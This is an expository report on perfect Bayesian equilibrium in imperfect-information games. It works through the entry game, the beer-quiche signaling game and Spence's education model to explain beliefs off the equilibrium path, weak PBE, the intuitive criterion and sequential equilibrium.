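# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in general-sum games with imperfect information: what it requires and why it is harder to compute than Nash equilibrium

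## Game trees, hidden information and what Nash equilibrium leaves open

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory for games that unfold in steps and in which players do not see everything that has happened, such as a card game or a negotiation in which only one side knows its own costs. It refines the standard concept, Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their plan while the others keep to theirs. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also specifies what each player believes at every point where they might have to move. Plans and beliefs must be consistent with each other, even at points that play should never reach. Game theorists disagree about how strict this consistency must be, so several definitions share the name. The extra requirements also make a perfect Bayesian equilibrium harder to work with than a Nash equilibrium in some senses, but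 not all.

### The game tree

An extensive-form game is a tree of moves. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches an end point, where every player receives a payoff. Each node before the end belongs either to a player or to chance. At a chance node, such as the deal of a card, the next branch is random, with fixed and commonly known probabilities. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, and each player tries to maximize their expected payoff.

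A game tree represents hidden information by grouping nodes into information sets. Each information set contains nodes that belong to one player and that this player cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every node in the set, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell the nodes apart. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. If Anne and Bob each pick heads or tails at the same moment, the tree can show Anne's choice first and put both of Bob's nodes into one information set, so that he chooses without knowing what she did. When every information set contains only one node, as in chess, the game has perfect information.

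*Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) describes a small poker game, credited to Binmore, that has all of these parts. Ann and Bob each put a dollar in the pot and draw one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. Chance picks one of six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. Ann looks at her card and either checks, which leads straight to comparing cards, or raises by a dollar. If she raises, Bob folds or calls. Suppose Bob holds the 2 and Ann has raised. She may have the 1 or the 3, and the two corresponding nodes make up one of Bob's information sets.

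The theory nearly always assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what they earlier knew or did. As Etessami (2014) defines it in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, two of a player's nodes may share an information set only if the paths to them pass through the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets, with the same actions taken there. A node therefore cannot share an information set with a later node on the same path.

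The assumption makes a large difference to computation, which two terms help describe. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. This is the usual formal criterion for "feasible on large inputs". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

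For games, the input is the whole tree, including its probabilities and payoffs. Etessami notes that with perfect recall, a lone player's best strategy can be found in polynomial time by working back from the end of the tree. Without perfect recall, even this one-player problem is NP-hard. A game with forgetful players may also have no Nash equilibrium when each player randomizes separately at each information set, and *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives a two-player example. The rest of this report therefore assumes finite trees and perfect recall.

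Poker is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be another's loss. The players may share some interests and conflict on others, as is typical in economic applications (Kartik 2009, *Lecture Notes for 1st Year Ph.D. Game Theory*).

### Strategies, payoffs and regret

A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action at every one of a player's information sets, including those that the plan itself rules out. Kartik gives the example of walking north along Amsterdam Avenue to find a door on 118th Street. The strategy "turn right at 118th" is incomplete until it also specifies an action at 119th, although nobody who follows it will get there. The extra instruction seems unnecessary when one person decides alone, but the other players in a game need the full plan to work out what would happen if they themselves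 acted differently. Crawford (2012), in *Lecture Slides*, adds that someone deciding alone can ignore events of probability zero, whereas in a game the players' strategies determine which events have probability zero.

Players may also randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, from which the player draws one before the game. A behaviour strategy is a probability distribution over actions at each information set, with a separate draw each time. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2²⁰ plans, over a million, but a behaviour strategy takes only 20 numbers. Kuhn's theorem, proved in 1953, states that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities over end points, whatever the other players do.

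Player i's behaviour strategy is σᵢ, the profile of all players' strategies is σ, and the strategies of everyone except i are σ₋ᵢ. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, write r(h, σ) for the reach probability of a node h, which is the probability that play reaches h under σ. It is the product of the probabilities of all moves on the path to h, including chance moves. The reach probability r(I, σ) of an information set I is the sum of the reach probabilities of its nodes. If Ann raises half the time with the 1 and always with the 3 in the poker game, the two nodes at which Bob holds the 2 and faces a raise have reach probabilities 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, so their information set has reach probability 1/4. An information set with reach probability zero is off the path.

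The expected payoff of player i weights the payoff uᵢ(z) at each end point z by the chance of ending there:

Uᵢ(σ) = Σ r(z, σ) · uᵢ(z), summed over all end points z.

The ex-ante regret of player i is the most that player could gain by switching to another strategy while the others stay put:

Regᵢ(σ) = max Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(σ), with the maximum over all strategies σᵢ′ of player i.

Ex-ante regret is calculated at the start of the game, before anyone has moved. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile at which every player's ex-ante regret is zero, and every finite game with perfect recall has at least one.

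In two-player zero-sum games, all Nash equilibria give the same payoffs, and if each player takes a strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) restates this classical result. It therefore hardly matters which equilibrium a calculation finds in these games. General-sum games lack this property, so the choice of equilibrium can matter a great deal.

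### The entry game

The following example is Kartik's. Player 1 is a firm deciding whether to enter a market that player 2 already occupies. Player 1 can stay out, which ends the game, or enter by one of two routes, In1 and In2. If player 1 enters, player 2 sees the entry but not the route, so the nodes after In1 and In2 form a single information set. Player 2 then chooses between Fight and Accommodate. Each cell of the table gives player 1's payoff first.

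| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| In1 | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| In2 | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

The profile (Out, Fight) is a Nash equilibrium because both players have zero regret. Player 1 receives 0 by staying out and would receive −1 by entering by either route, since player 2 plans to fight. Player 2 receives 2 and would receive 2 under any other plan, since player 1 never enters.

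The prediction is still strange. If player 1 entered, fighting would give player 2 −1, while accommodating would give 0 after In1 and 1 after In2. Fight is worse at both nodes, so player 2 should accommodate even without knowing whether player 1 chose In1 or In2. Player 1 stays out only because it expects player 2 to fight, which player 2 would have no reason to do. Economists call this a non-credible threat, although player 2 need not have threatened anything.

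A Nash equilibrium can prescribe any action at an information set that play never reaches, provided this gives no other player a profitable deviation. Suppose player 1 plays In1 with probability p₁ and In2 with probability p₂. By switching from Fight to Accommodate, player 2 gains 1 after In1 and 2 after In2, so the expected payoff rises by p₁ + 2p₂. If player 1 always plays Out, both probabilities are zero and player 2 gains nothing by switching. In general, ex-ante regret multiplies the loss from a bad choice by the probability that play reaches that choice, which is zero off the equilibrium path.

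The game has one Nash equilibrium without this defect, (In1, Accommodate), with payoffs 3 and 0. If player 1 enters with any positive probability, player 2 does strictly better by accommodating, and player 1's best reply to Accommodate is In1. In every other equilibrium, player 1 stays out for certain. Let q be the probability with which player 2 plans to fight. Player 1's expected payoff is −q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 4q from In1 and 2 − 3q from In2. Staying out gives 0, so it is optimal exactly when q is at least 3/4, and every q from 3/4 to 1 gives an equilibrium with the defect.

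This example also shows a difference between zero-sum and general-sum games. The two kinds of equilibrium give payoffs of (0, 2) and (3, 0), so player 1 prefers the second and player 2 the first. Combining a strategy from each may not produce an equilibrium. If player 1 plays Out from the first and player 2 plays Accommodate from the second, player 1 has a regret of 3.

### Subgame perfection

The first remedy was subgame-perfect equilibrium, a strategy profile that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. A subgame is a part of the tree that could be played as a game on its own. It starts at a node that is alone in its information set, contains everything that can follow from that node, and does not split any information set. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965 in a study of competition among a few large firms.

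Subgame perfection works well when there is only one way into the market. In Kartik's simpler version of the game, the payoffs are (0, 2) if player 1 stays out, (−3, −1) if player 1 enters and player 2 fights, and (2, 1) if player 1 enters and player 2 accommodates. Player 2's node is alone in its information set, so it begins a subgame in which only player 2 moves. The only equilibrium of that subgame is to accommodate, because player 2 gets 1 instead of −1. Subgame perfection therefore correctly rules out the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out for fear of a fight.

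When the second route is restored, a subgame cannot start at the node after In1 or the node after In2, because both nodes are in the same information set of player 2 and a subgame cannot split an information set. The only subgame left is the whole game, so subgame perfection requires only a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, and (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect. Player 2's decision is still as obvious as before, because player 2 has only lost sight of which route was taken, and the route does not affect which response is better.

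Such cases are common. Crawford judges that most games posing a nontrivial question about sequential play have no subgame other than the whole game, so all their Nash equilibria are subgame perfect. Private information routinely has this effect. In the poker game, chance deals the cards at the root, and neither Ann nor Bob sees the other's card before choosing. Every later decision node therefore shares its information set with another node, so no subgame starts there.

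### What player 2 believes

Judging whether Fight is a good choice when player 2 has to move requires player 2's expected payoff from that point on. The expected payoff from a single node h onward, Uᵢ(σ | h), depends only on moves after h, so it is defined even if σ never reaches h. But player 2 knows only the information set, so the payoffs at its two nodes must be averaged with some weights. If σ reaches the information set I with positive probability, Bayes' rule gives node h the weight r(h, σ)/r(I, σ). For example, Bob, holding the 2 and facing a raise, should put 1/3 on Ann having the 1 and 2/3 on her having the 3. Under (Out, Fight), play never reaches player 2's information set, so the formula gives 0/0 and doesn't determine the weights.

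The weights must therefore come from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the nodes of an information set. Let μ be the probability that player 2 assigns to In1 after seeing an entry. Fight yields −1 whatever μ is, while Accommodate yields 0 · μ + 1 · (1 − μ) = 1 − μ, which is never below 0. Fight is therefore worse than Accommodate under every belief, which is why Kartik discards (Out, Fight).

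In this game, the argument holds for any value of μ only because of the particular payoffs. If fighting after In1 paid player 2 +1 instead of −1, Fight would yield μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1, which is at least as good as Accommodate exactly when μ is 2/3 or more. The profile (Out, Fight) would still be a Nash equilibrium and still subgame perfect. Whether it makes sense depends on what player 2 would believe after an unexpected entry, and a solution has to state that belief because the two strategies don't specify it.

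Selten (1975) recognized that his 1965 definition fell short. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, he renamed it "subgame perfect" and conceded in the abstract that "the earlier use of the word 'perfect' was premature". His new concept did not use explicit beliefs. He supposed instead that players occasionally make mistakes, so that every information set has some chance of being reached, and examined what happens as the probability of mistakes approaches zero.

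Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) made beliefs part of the solution. They required every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, and pointed out that this requirement can't be stated without specifying what players believe at each information set, including those off the equilibrium path. Their concept, sequential equilibrium, also restricts which beliefs are allowed at those unreached sets. Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium differ in how much of that restriction they keep.

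## Writing down strategies and beliefs and checking them by hand

Anyone who proposes a perfect Bayesian equilibrium has to show that the strategies are optimal given the beliefs and that the beliefs are consistent with the strategies. In small games, checking both requires only arithmetic.

### Assessments and sequential rationality

An assessment is a pair (σ, μ), where σ is a profile of behaviour strategies and μ is a belief system. For every information set I, the belief system assigns a probability μ(h | I) to each node h in I. If an information set has only one node, that probability is 1 and is usually omitted. In the entry game, an assessment consists of player 1's probabilities for Out, In1 and In2, player 2's probability of fighting, and the probability player 2 assigns to In1 after an entry.

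With a belief in hand, player i can calculate an expected payoff at I. Konicki and colleagues call it the believed utility:

Uᵢ(σ, μ | I) = Σ μ(h | I) · Uᵢ(σ | h), summed over all nodes h in I.

The formula is conditional on play having reached I, however unlikely that was, so unlike ex-ante regret, it counts the full loss from a bad choice off the path of play.

An assessment is sequentially rational if no player can raise their believed utility at any of their information sets by switching strategy:

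Uᵢ(σ, μ | I) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ, μ | I) for every player i, every information set I of that player and every strategy σᵢ′.

The alternative σᵢ′ may change the action at I, the actions at the player's later information sets, or both.

Sequential rationality alone doesn't require beliefs to match the players' strategies. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium (weak PBE) adds the least demanding requirement of this kind, that μ(h | I) equal the Bayes' rule weight r(h, σ)/r(I, σ) wherever r(I, σ) is positive. Off the path, where r(I, σ) = 0, it allows any belief. Some authors call the same concept weak sequential equilibrium.

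In the entry game, Fight is worse than Accommodate under every belief, so (Out, Fight) cannot be part of a weak PBE. Player 1's best reply to Accommodate is In1, and Bayes' rule then requires the belief to put probability 1 on In1. The only weak PBE is therefore (In1, Accommodate) with that belief.

Weak PBE allows more in the altered version of that game, where Fight is optimal if player 2 thinks In1 is likely enough. (Out, Fight) is a weak PBE of that version, even if player 2 has no reason to hold the belief that supports it.

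Every weak PBE is also a Nash equilibrium. A player's own strategy does not affect the chance of reaching the information sets where they might make their first move. Their expected payoff is therefore the sum of their believed utilities at these sets, each weighted by the set's reach probability, plus whatever they receive on paths where they never move. Sequential rationality maximizes the believed utility at every set with positive weight. Sets with zero weight do not affect the sum, so the player has no ex-ante regret.

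### Testing one change at a time

Checking sequential rationality means comparing a strategy with every alternative plan, and there can be many. Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle* gives an example with 16 decision nodes and two actions at each. This game has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of actions, so a proposed solution has 65,535 alternatives. Under the one-deviation principle, 16 comparisons are enough, because if no player can gain by changing their action at a single information set and then returning to their original strategy, no player can gain by changing several actions together. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the theory of optimal decisions over many steps.

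Randomized strategies are no harder to check. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) states the single-set test in terms of pure actions. We calculate the believed utility of taking each action at I and following the strategy afterwards. Every action that the strategy plays with positive probability at I must have the highest of these values.

To prove the principle, suppose a player at I could gain by changing several actions, and undo the last change on some path. Because no single change is profitable, undoing it does not lower the player's payoff, as judged by the belief at that later information set. If that belief follows from the one at I, the payoff as judged at I does not fall either. Repeating this step restores the original strategy without any loss, which contradicts the supposed gain.

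The argument fails if the later belief does not follow from the earlier one. A game from Battigalli's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2026) shows how. Player 1 has one of two types, which player 2 cannot observe. Player 1 either ends the game and receives 1, or passes the move to player 2. If player 2 stops, player 2 receives 1 and player 1 receives 0. If player 2 continues, player 2 guesses the type and receives 3 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

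Suppose both types of player 1 end the game at once. Player 2's information sets are then off the path, and weak PBE allows any beliefs there. Let player 2 be certain of type A when choosing whether to continue, but certain of type B when the time comes to guess. Player 2's strategy is to stop, and to guess B after continuing. This passes every single-change test:

- At the guess, B pays an expected 3 and A pays 0.
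- At the earlier choice, stopping pays 1. Continuing leads to a guess of B, which player 2 at that point expects to be wrong, so it pays 0.
- Player 1 receives 1 by ending the game and 0 by passing the move.

But the strategy is not sequentially rational. A player who is certain of type A should continue and guess A, for a payoff of 3. No belief could justify stopping, because continuing and guessing the more likely type gives an expected payoff of at least 3/2.

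Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, identified a condition, now called pre-consistency, that prevents this. When one of a player's information sets follows another, the player's belief at the later set must be derived from the belief at the earlier one by Bayes' rule whenever possible. Perea's *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002) weakened the condition to "updating consistency" and showed that nothing weaker is enough for the principle to hold for all payoffs.

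In Battigalli's game, player 2 changed their belief about player 1 even though only player 2 had moved in between. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, explains why perfect recall makes this unreasonable. All nodes in an information set follow the same sequence of the player's own actions, so the probabilities of those actions contribute the same factor to every node's reach probability. That factor cancels when a node's probability is divided by the total for the set, so a player's own move gives them no information about what the others have done.

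Sequential equilibrium guarantees pre-consistency, but weak PBE does not. Someone checking a weak PBE should therefore either confirm that each player's beliefs follow from one another before testing only single changes, or test combined changes too.

### A procedure for signaling games

Most hand calculations concern signaling games, which have two players. Chance draws the sender's type, which only the sender sees. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees the message and chooses an action. A message can be any observable act, such as getting a degree, and sending it may lower the sender's payoff.

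Each player moves only once on any path in these games, so it is enough to test changes to one action at a time. The differences between competing definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium also matter less than usual, since every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a signaling game is also a sequential equilibrium, as Zeng (2025) notes in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*.

If type t has prior probability p(t) and sends message m with probability σ(m | t), the receiver's belief after m is

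μ(t | m) = p(t) · σ(m | t) / Σ p(t′) · σ(m | t′), summed over all types t′.

This is the earlier ratio of reach probabilities, because the path to each of the receiver's nodes consists of one chance move and one message.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sorts the equilibria by how much the messages reveal. In a pooling equilibrium all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it. In a separating equilibrium each type sends a different message and the receiver learns the type. Everything else is semi-separating, for instance when one type randomizes between its own message and another type's. The search for an equilibrium can then go as follows:

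1. Guess which types pool and which separate.
2. Calculate the receiver's belief after each message in use, and the receiver's best response to it.
3. For each unused message, find the responses that would keep every type from switching to it, and then the beliefs under which such a response is optimal. If there are none, drop the guess.
4. Test every alternative action at every information set, including the receiver's responses to unused messages.

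Step 3 reverses the calculation in step 2. Because Bayes' rule does not determine a belief here, one starts with the response that the equilibrium needs and finds the beliefs that would make that response optimal.

### The beer-quiche game

*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) introduced the standard example. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to fight the sender or defer. Strong senders prefer beer and weak senders prefer quiche. A sender gets 1 for the preferred breakfast and 2 more if the receiver defers. The receiver gets 1 for fighting a weak sender or deferring to a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the sender's payoff first.

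| | Fight | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

The receiver has two information sets, one after each breakfast, and each contains a node for the strong type and a node for the weak type. Let w be the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being weak. Fighting gives the receiver an expected payoff of w, and deferring gives 1 − w. The receiver therefore fights if w is above 1/2, defers if it is below, and may choose either action or randomize if it is exactly 1/2.

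Suppose first that both types choose beer. After beer, the belief in the weak type is 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1, so the receiver defers. The strong type gets 3, the highest payoff in the table, and has no reason to switch. The weak type gets 2. If the receiver fights with probability f after quiche, switching gives the weak type f + 3(1 − f) = 3 − 2f, which is no more than 2 exactly when f is at least 1/2. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) gives the same threshold. The receiver will fight with positive probability only if w, the belief in the weak type, is at least 1/2 after quiche. So pooling on beer is an equilibrium with any such belief. If w is above 1/2, the receiver fights for certain, and if w is exactly 1/2, the receiver can fight with any probability from 1/2 to 1.

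Pooling on quiche works the same way with the types reversed. After quiche, the receiver believes the sender is weak with probability 0.1 and so defers, which gives the weak type the maximum payoff of 3. The strong type gets 2 and would get 3 − 2f by switching to beer, where f is now the probability of a fight after beer. The receiver must again fight at least half the time after the unused breakfast, which requires a belief of at least 1/2 that a beer drinker is weak. Weak PBE permits this belief, even though only one sender in ten is weak and strong senders prefer beer.

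The receiver's expected payoff is 0.9 in both equilibria. The strong type prefers the beer equilibrium, 3 to 2, and the weak type prefers the quiche equilibrium by the same margin.

No separating equilibrium exists because the weak type would gain by copying the strong one. If strong senders choose beer and weak senders choose quiche, the receiver learns the type, so it defers after beer and fights after quiche. The weak type then gets 1 but could get 2 by drinking beer. If strong senders choose quiche and weak senders choose beer, the receiver fights after beer and defers after quiche. The weak type then gets 0 but could get 3 by eating quiche.

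The remaining case is semi-separating strategies, in which at least one type randomizes. Let f_B and f_Q be the probabilities of a fight after beer and after quiche. The strong type gets 3 − 2f_B from beer and 2 − 2f_Q from quiche, so it is willing to randomize only if f_B exceeds f_Q by exactly 1/2. The weak type gets 2 − 2f_B from beer and 3 − 2f_Q from quiche, so it is willing to randomize only if f_Q exceeds f_B by exactly 1/2. These conditions cannot both hold, so at most one type randomizes.

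- If the strong type randomizes, the weak type strictly prefers quiche. Only strong senders drink beer, so the receiver never fights after beer, and f_B cannot exceed f_Q.
- If the weak type randomizes, the strong type strictly prefers beer. Only weak senders eat quiche, so f_Q is 1 and f_B would have to be 1/2. The receiver would randomize after beer only with a belief of exactly 1/2 in the weak type, but Bayes' rule gives at most 0.1.

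The two kinds of pooling are therefore the only equilibria.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps argued that the belief behind the quiche equilibrium is implausible. A weak sender gets 3 in that equilibrium and could get at most 2 by drinking beer, while a strong sender gets 2 and could get as much as 3. A receiver who sees beer should therefore conclude that the sender is strong, and defer. The strong sender would then gain by switching to beer, so the quiche equilibrium does not hold under this belief.

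Their intuitive criterion turns this reasoning into a two-step test. Zeng states it for a given equilibrium and an unused message m. The first step finds the set D of types that could do at least as well by sending m as they do in equilibrium, if the receiver gave the most favorable response that is optimal under some belief. The second step assumes the receiver believes that the sender's type is in D. The equilibrium fails if some type in D would then gain from sending m even under the least favorable of the receiver's optimal responses.

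In the quiche equilibrium, D for beer contains only the strong type. That type would gain 1 by switching to beer, so the criterion eliminates the equilibrium. In the beer equilibrium, the strong type already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so D for quiche contains only the weak type. The receiver would fight a sender known to be weak, so switching to quiche would lower the weak type's payoff from 2 to 1, and the beer equilibrium passes the criterion.

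The criterion uses the sender's payoffs, which do not enter Bayes' rule. Stronger consistency rules based only on the tree's structure would not eliminate the quiche equilibrium, which is already a sequential equilibrium.

Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion is "not completely intuitive", and the best-known objection comes from Joseph Stiglitz. In Wolitzky's account of the reasoning behind the criterion, a sender who deviates makes an implicit speech about why the receiver should draw a particular conclusion. Critics reply that if senders can make such speeches, the receiver should also draw conclusions when a sender makes no speech.

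Zeng illustrates the objection with Michael Spence's model of education. A worker has productivity 1 (the low type) with probability p and productivity 2 (the high type) otherwise. Education doesn't make workers more productive, and a level m costs the worker m divided by their productivity. Employers observe only the education and pay the expected productivity. In a pooling equilibrium, nobody gets any education and everyone earns 2 − p. In a separating equilibrium, low types get none and high types get m = 1, with payoffs of 1 and 1.5. If p is 0.01, both types get 1.99 in the pooling equilibrium, much more than in the separating one. The intuitive criterion nevertheless eliminates the pooling equilibrium and keeps the separating one.

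When everyone is expected to get no education, every worker earns 1.99. At an education level of 0.015 and the top wage of 2, a low type would net 1.985 after the cost of education, which is less than 1.99, and a high type would net 1.9925, which is more. By the criterion, employers should take anyone with this education for a high type, so high types deviate. But if all high types did this, employers would infer that workers with no education are low types and pay them 1. Low types would then copy the high types, and the wage at 0.015 would fall to 1.99. A high type would then net 1.9825, less than before the deviation. The criterion changes the belief after the unused message but keeps the belief after the usual message, although the two beliefs cannot both be right.

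The objection is weaker in the beer-quiche game. Suppose strong senders switch from quiche to beer. The receiver then infers that quiche eaters are weak and fights them, so weak senders get 1 and would rather drink beer too. Once everyone drinks beer, the receiver's belief that the sender is weak returns to 0.1, and the receiver defers. The strong type gets 3, still more than the 2 it got before switching. Zeng builds a selection rule on chains of reactions like this one, and it also picks the beer equilibrium.

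However, Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proposed "undefeated" equilibrium in 1993 to avoid Stiglitz's objection to the criterion, and it keeps both pooling equilibria. Under their rule, an alternative equilibrium counts against the current one only if all the types that send the unused message in the alternative are at least as well off there. Weak senders are worse off in the beer equilibrium, so it does not count against the quiche equilibrium.

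Two other approaches favor beer without relying on imagined speeches. Wolitzky works through a 2021 model by Denti in which the receiver must pay to observe the breakfast. A receiver who expects everyone to eat quiche would not pay to check, so having beer would not make a fight more likely. Strong senders therefore drink beer in every equilibrium, and as the cost of observation shrinks to zero, weak senders almost always do too. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) responds to the complaint that the criterion assumes too much rationality. In its evolutionary model, pooling on beer is the most common state in populations of more than 20, and pooling on quiche is rare at every population size.

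The criterion can also be too lenient. In another of Cho and Kreps's examples, which Zeng calls the hiding game, a sender has one of two equally likely types. One message ends the game with 0 for both players. After the other message, the receiver chooses among three actions:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −1, 3 | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Type 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | −2, 3 |

If both types continue, the receiver's best response is a₂, which pays 2 against an average of 1.5 for either alternative, and both types get 1. In another equilibrium, both types end the game because the receiver would answer a continuation with a₃, which is optimal if the receiver puts at least 2/3 on type 2. Everyone is worse off than in the first equilibrium, but the intuitive criterion does not eliminate the second. The criterion restricts beliefs only by excluding types that could not gain from deviating. Here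 both types could gain from continuing, so D contains both, and the second step still allows the receiver to hold the belief that makes a₃ optimal.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to leave out an off-path belief. "Both types drink beer and the receiver defers" describes what happens in the beer equilibrium, but it is not an assessment because it omits the receiver's response to quiche and the belief that justifies it, which must put probability at least 1/2 on the sender being weak. Using the prior as that belief does not work, because at 0.1 the receiver would defer after quiche and the weak type would switch to quiche to get 3.

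Another easy mistake is to test deviations only on the path of play. Suppose both sender types drink beer, and the receiver defers after beer but would fight after quiche, while believing that a quiche eater is weak with probability 0.3. Neither type gains by switching to quiche, and deferring after beer is optimal, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But after quiche, the receiver's expected payoff is 0.3 from fighting and 0.7 from deferring, so fighting is not optimal and the assessment is not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Finding this failure requires a test at the information set after quiche, which play never reaches.

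Finally, a player's belief about the others should not change just because that player has deviated. A card player who meant to fold but raises learns nothing about the opponent's hand by raising. The opponent's reply may be informative, so the player should update on it using the opponent's strategy, starting from the belief held before the raise.

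## Choosing a rule for beliefs after unexpected moves

Every definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) requires sequential rationality. The definitions differ in their consistency condition, the rule that ties beliefs to strategies, and especially in what it requires off the equilibrium path. Battigalli tells his students that no notion of PBE is universally accepted, although the concept is widely used. In his account, game theorists wanted conditions beyond Bayes' rule, such as that players with the same information hold the same beliefs, but they often relied on intuition and examples instead of stating those conditions exactly.

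### Where weak PBE goes wrong

Weak PBE does not restrict beliefs off the equilibrium path, and a three-player game shows why this is too permissive. Player 1 either stops or continues. If player 1 stops, player 1 gets 2 and the others get 0. If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses d or e, and then player 3 chooses L or R without seeing player 2's choice. The table gives the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 after player 1 continues.

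| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| d | 3, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| e | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The strategies "stop, d, R", with player 3 certain that player 2 chose e, form a weak PBE. Player 1 gets 2 by stopping and would get 0 by continuing, because player 3 would answer with R. Player 2 gets 1 from d and 0 from e. Player 3 prefers R because it is certain of e. Every action is therefore optimal given the beliefs, and weak PBE allows any belief at player 3's information set because play never reaches it.

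This weak PBE is not subgame perfect. Player 2's node is the only node in its information set and starts a subgame, in which d is better than e for player 2 whatever player 3 does. Player 3's best reply to d is L, so d and R do not form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is "continue, d, L". Its payoffs are 3, 1 and 1, which are better for every player than those in the weak PBE.

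In the entry game, by contrast, (Out, Fight) was subgame perfect but not a weak PBE, so neither concept implies the other. The problem in the stop-or-continue game is player 3's belief. Only player 1 has moved unexpectedly, which gives player 3 no reason to doubt that player 2 chose d.

### Limits of small mistakes

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium has the strictest consistency rule in common use. An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent under this rule if there is a sequence of fully mixed strategy profiles σᵏ that converges to σ and whose belief systems μᵏ converge to μ. Each σᵏ gives every action positive probability, so play can reach every information set and Bayes' rule determines all of μᵏ. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational.

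In the stop-or-continue game, suppose player 1 continues by mistake with probability ε and player 2 chooses e by mistake with probability δ. Player 3's belief in e is then

εδ / (ε(1 − δ) + εδ) = δ,

which goes to zero as the mistakes become rarer. The probability of player 1's mistake cancels, so it doesn't matter how surprising the decision to continue was. Player 3 must believe in d and play L.

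The rule does not specify which of a player's own deviations is more likely. In the altered entry game, Fight was optimal if player 2 assigned probability at least 2/3 to In1 after an entry. If player 1 chooses In1 by mistake with probability 2ε and In2 with probability ε, player 2's belief in In1 is exactly 2/3. So (Out, Fight) is part of a sequential equilibrium of that game, and no weaker rule can exclude it.

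Streufert (2012), in *Additive Plausibility Characterizes the Supports of Consistent Assessments*, considers the rule natural because it keeps beliefs that we do not know how to model close to beliefs that we do. Its consequences are not always obvious, however. He adapts a game from a 1987 article by Kreps and Garey Ramey, in which a manager oversees two workers. Each worker has a switch, and a lamp lights up only if both switches are on. The manager expects both to work but finds the lamp dark. If each worker dozes with probability ε, the odds of "both dozed", "only the first dozed" and "only the second dozed" are

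ε² : ε(1 − ε) : ε(1 − ε).

In the limit, the manager assigns probability 0 to both workers having dozed and 1/2 to each having dozed alone. Other mistake probabilities can change the split between the workers, but the probability that both dozed always goes to zero. A manager who puts 0.2 on both and 0.4 on each alone violates the rule, though the belief doesn't look unreasonable.

The same tree is a counterexample to the original justification of the rule. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a player with a consistent belief could always explain a surprise by supposing that everyone was following some other strategy profile. No such profile yields the belief 0, 1/2 and 1/2, because if the workers choose independently and never doze together, one of them never dozes, and a dark lamp is always the other's fault. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, recounts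 that Kreps and Ramey found a game in which every sequential equilibrium has this problem. They concluded that "no single alternate notion of 'consistent beliefs' seems ideal".

Complaints about the rule are common. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, collect several, including Osborne and Rubinstein's description of it as a "rather opaque technical assumption" and Kreps's remark that many bodies lie buried in the definition. They object on practical grounds that the definition requires a suitable sequence to exist but gives no method for constructing one. Streufert adds that showing an assessment is consistent, which takes one sequence, is easier than showing that no sequence works. Algorithms can decide whether an assessment is consistent, but they require considerably more machinery than Bayes' rule.

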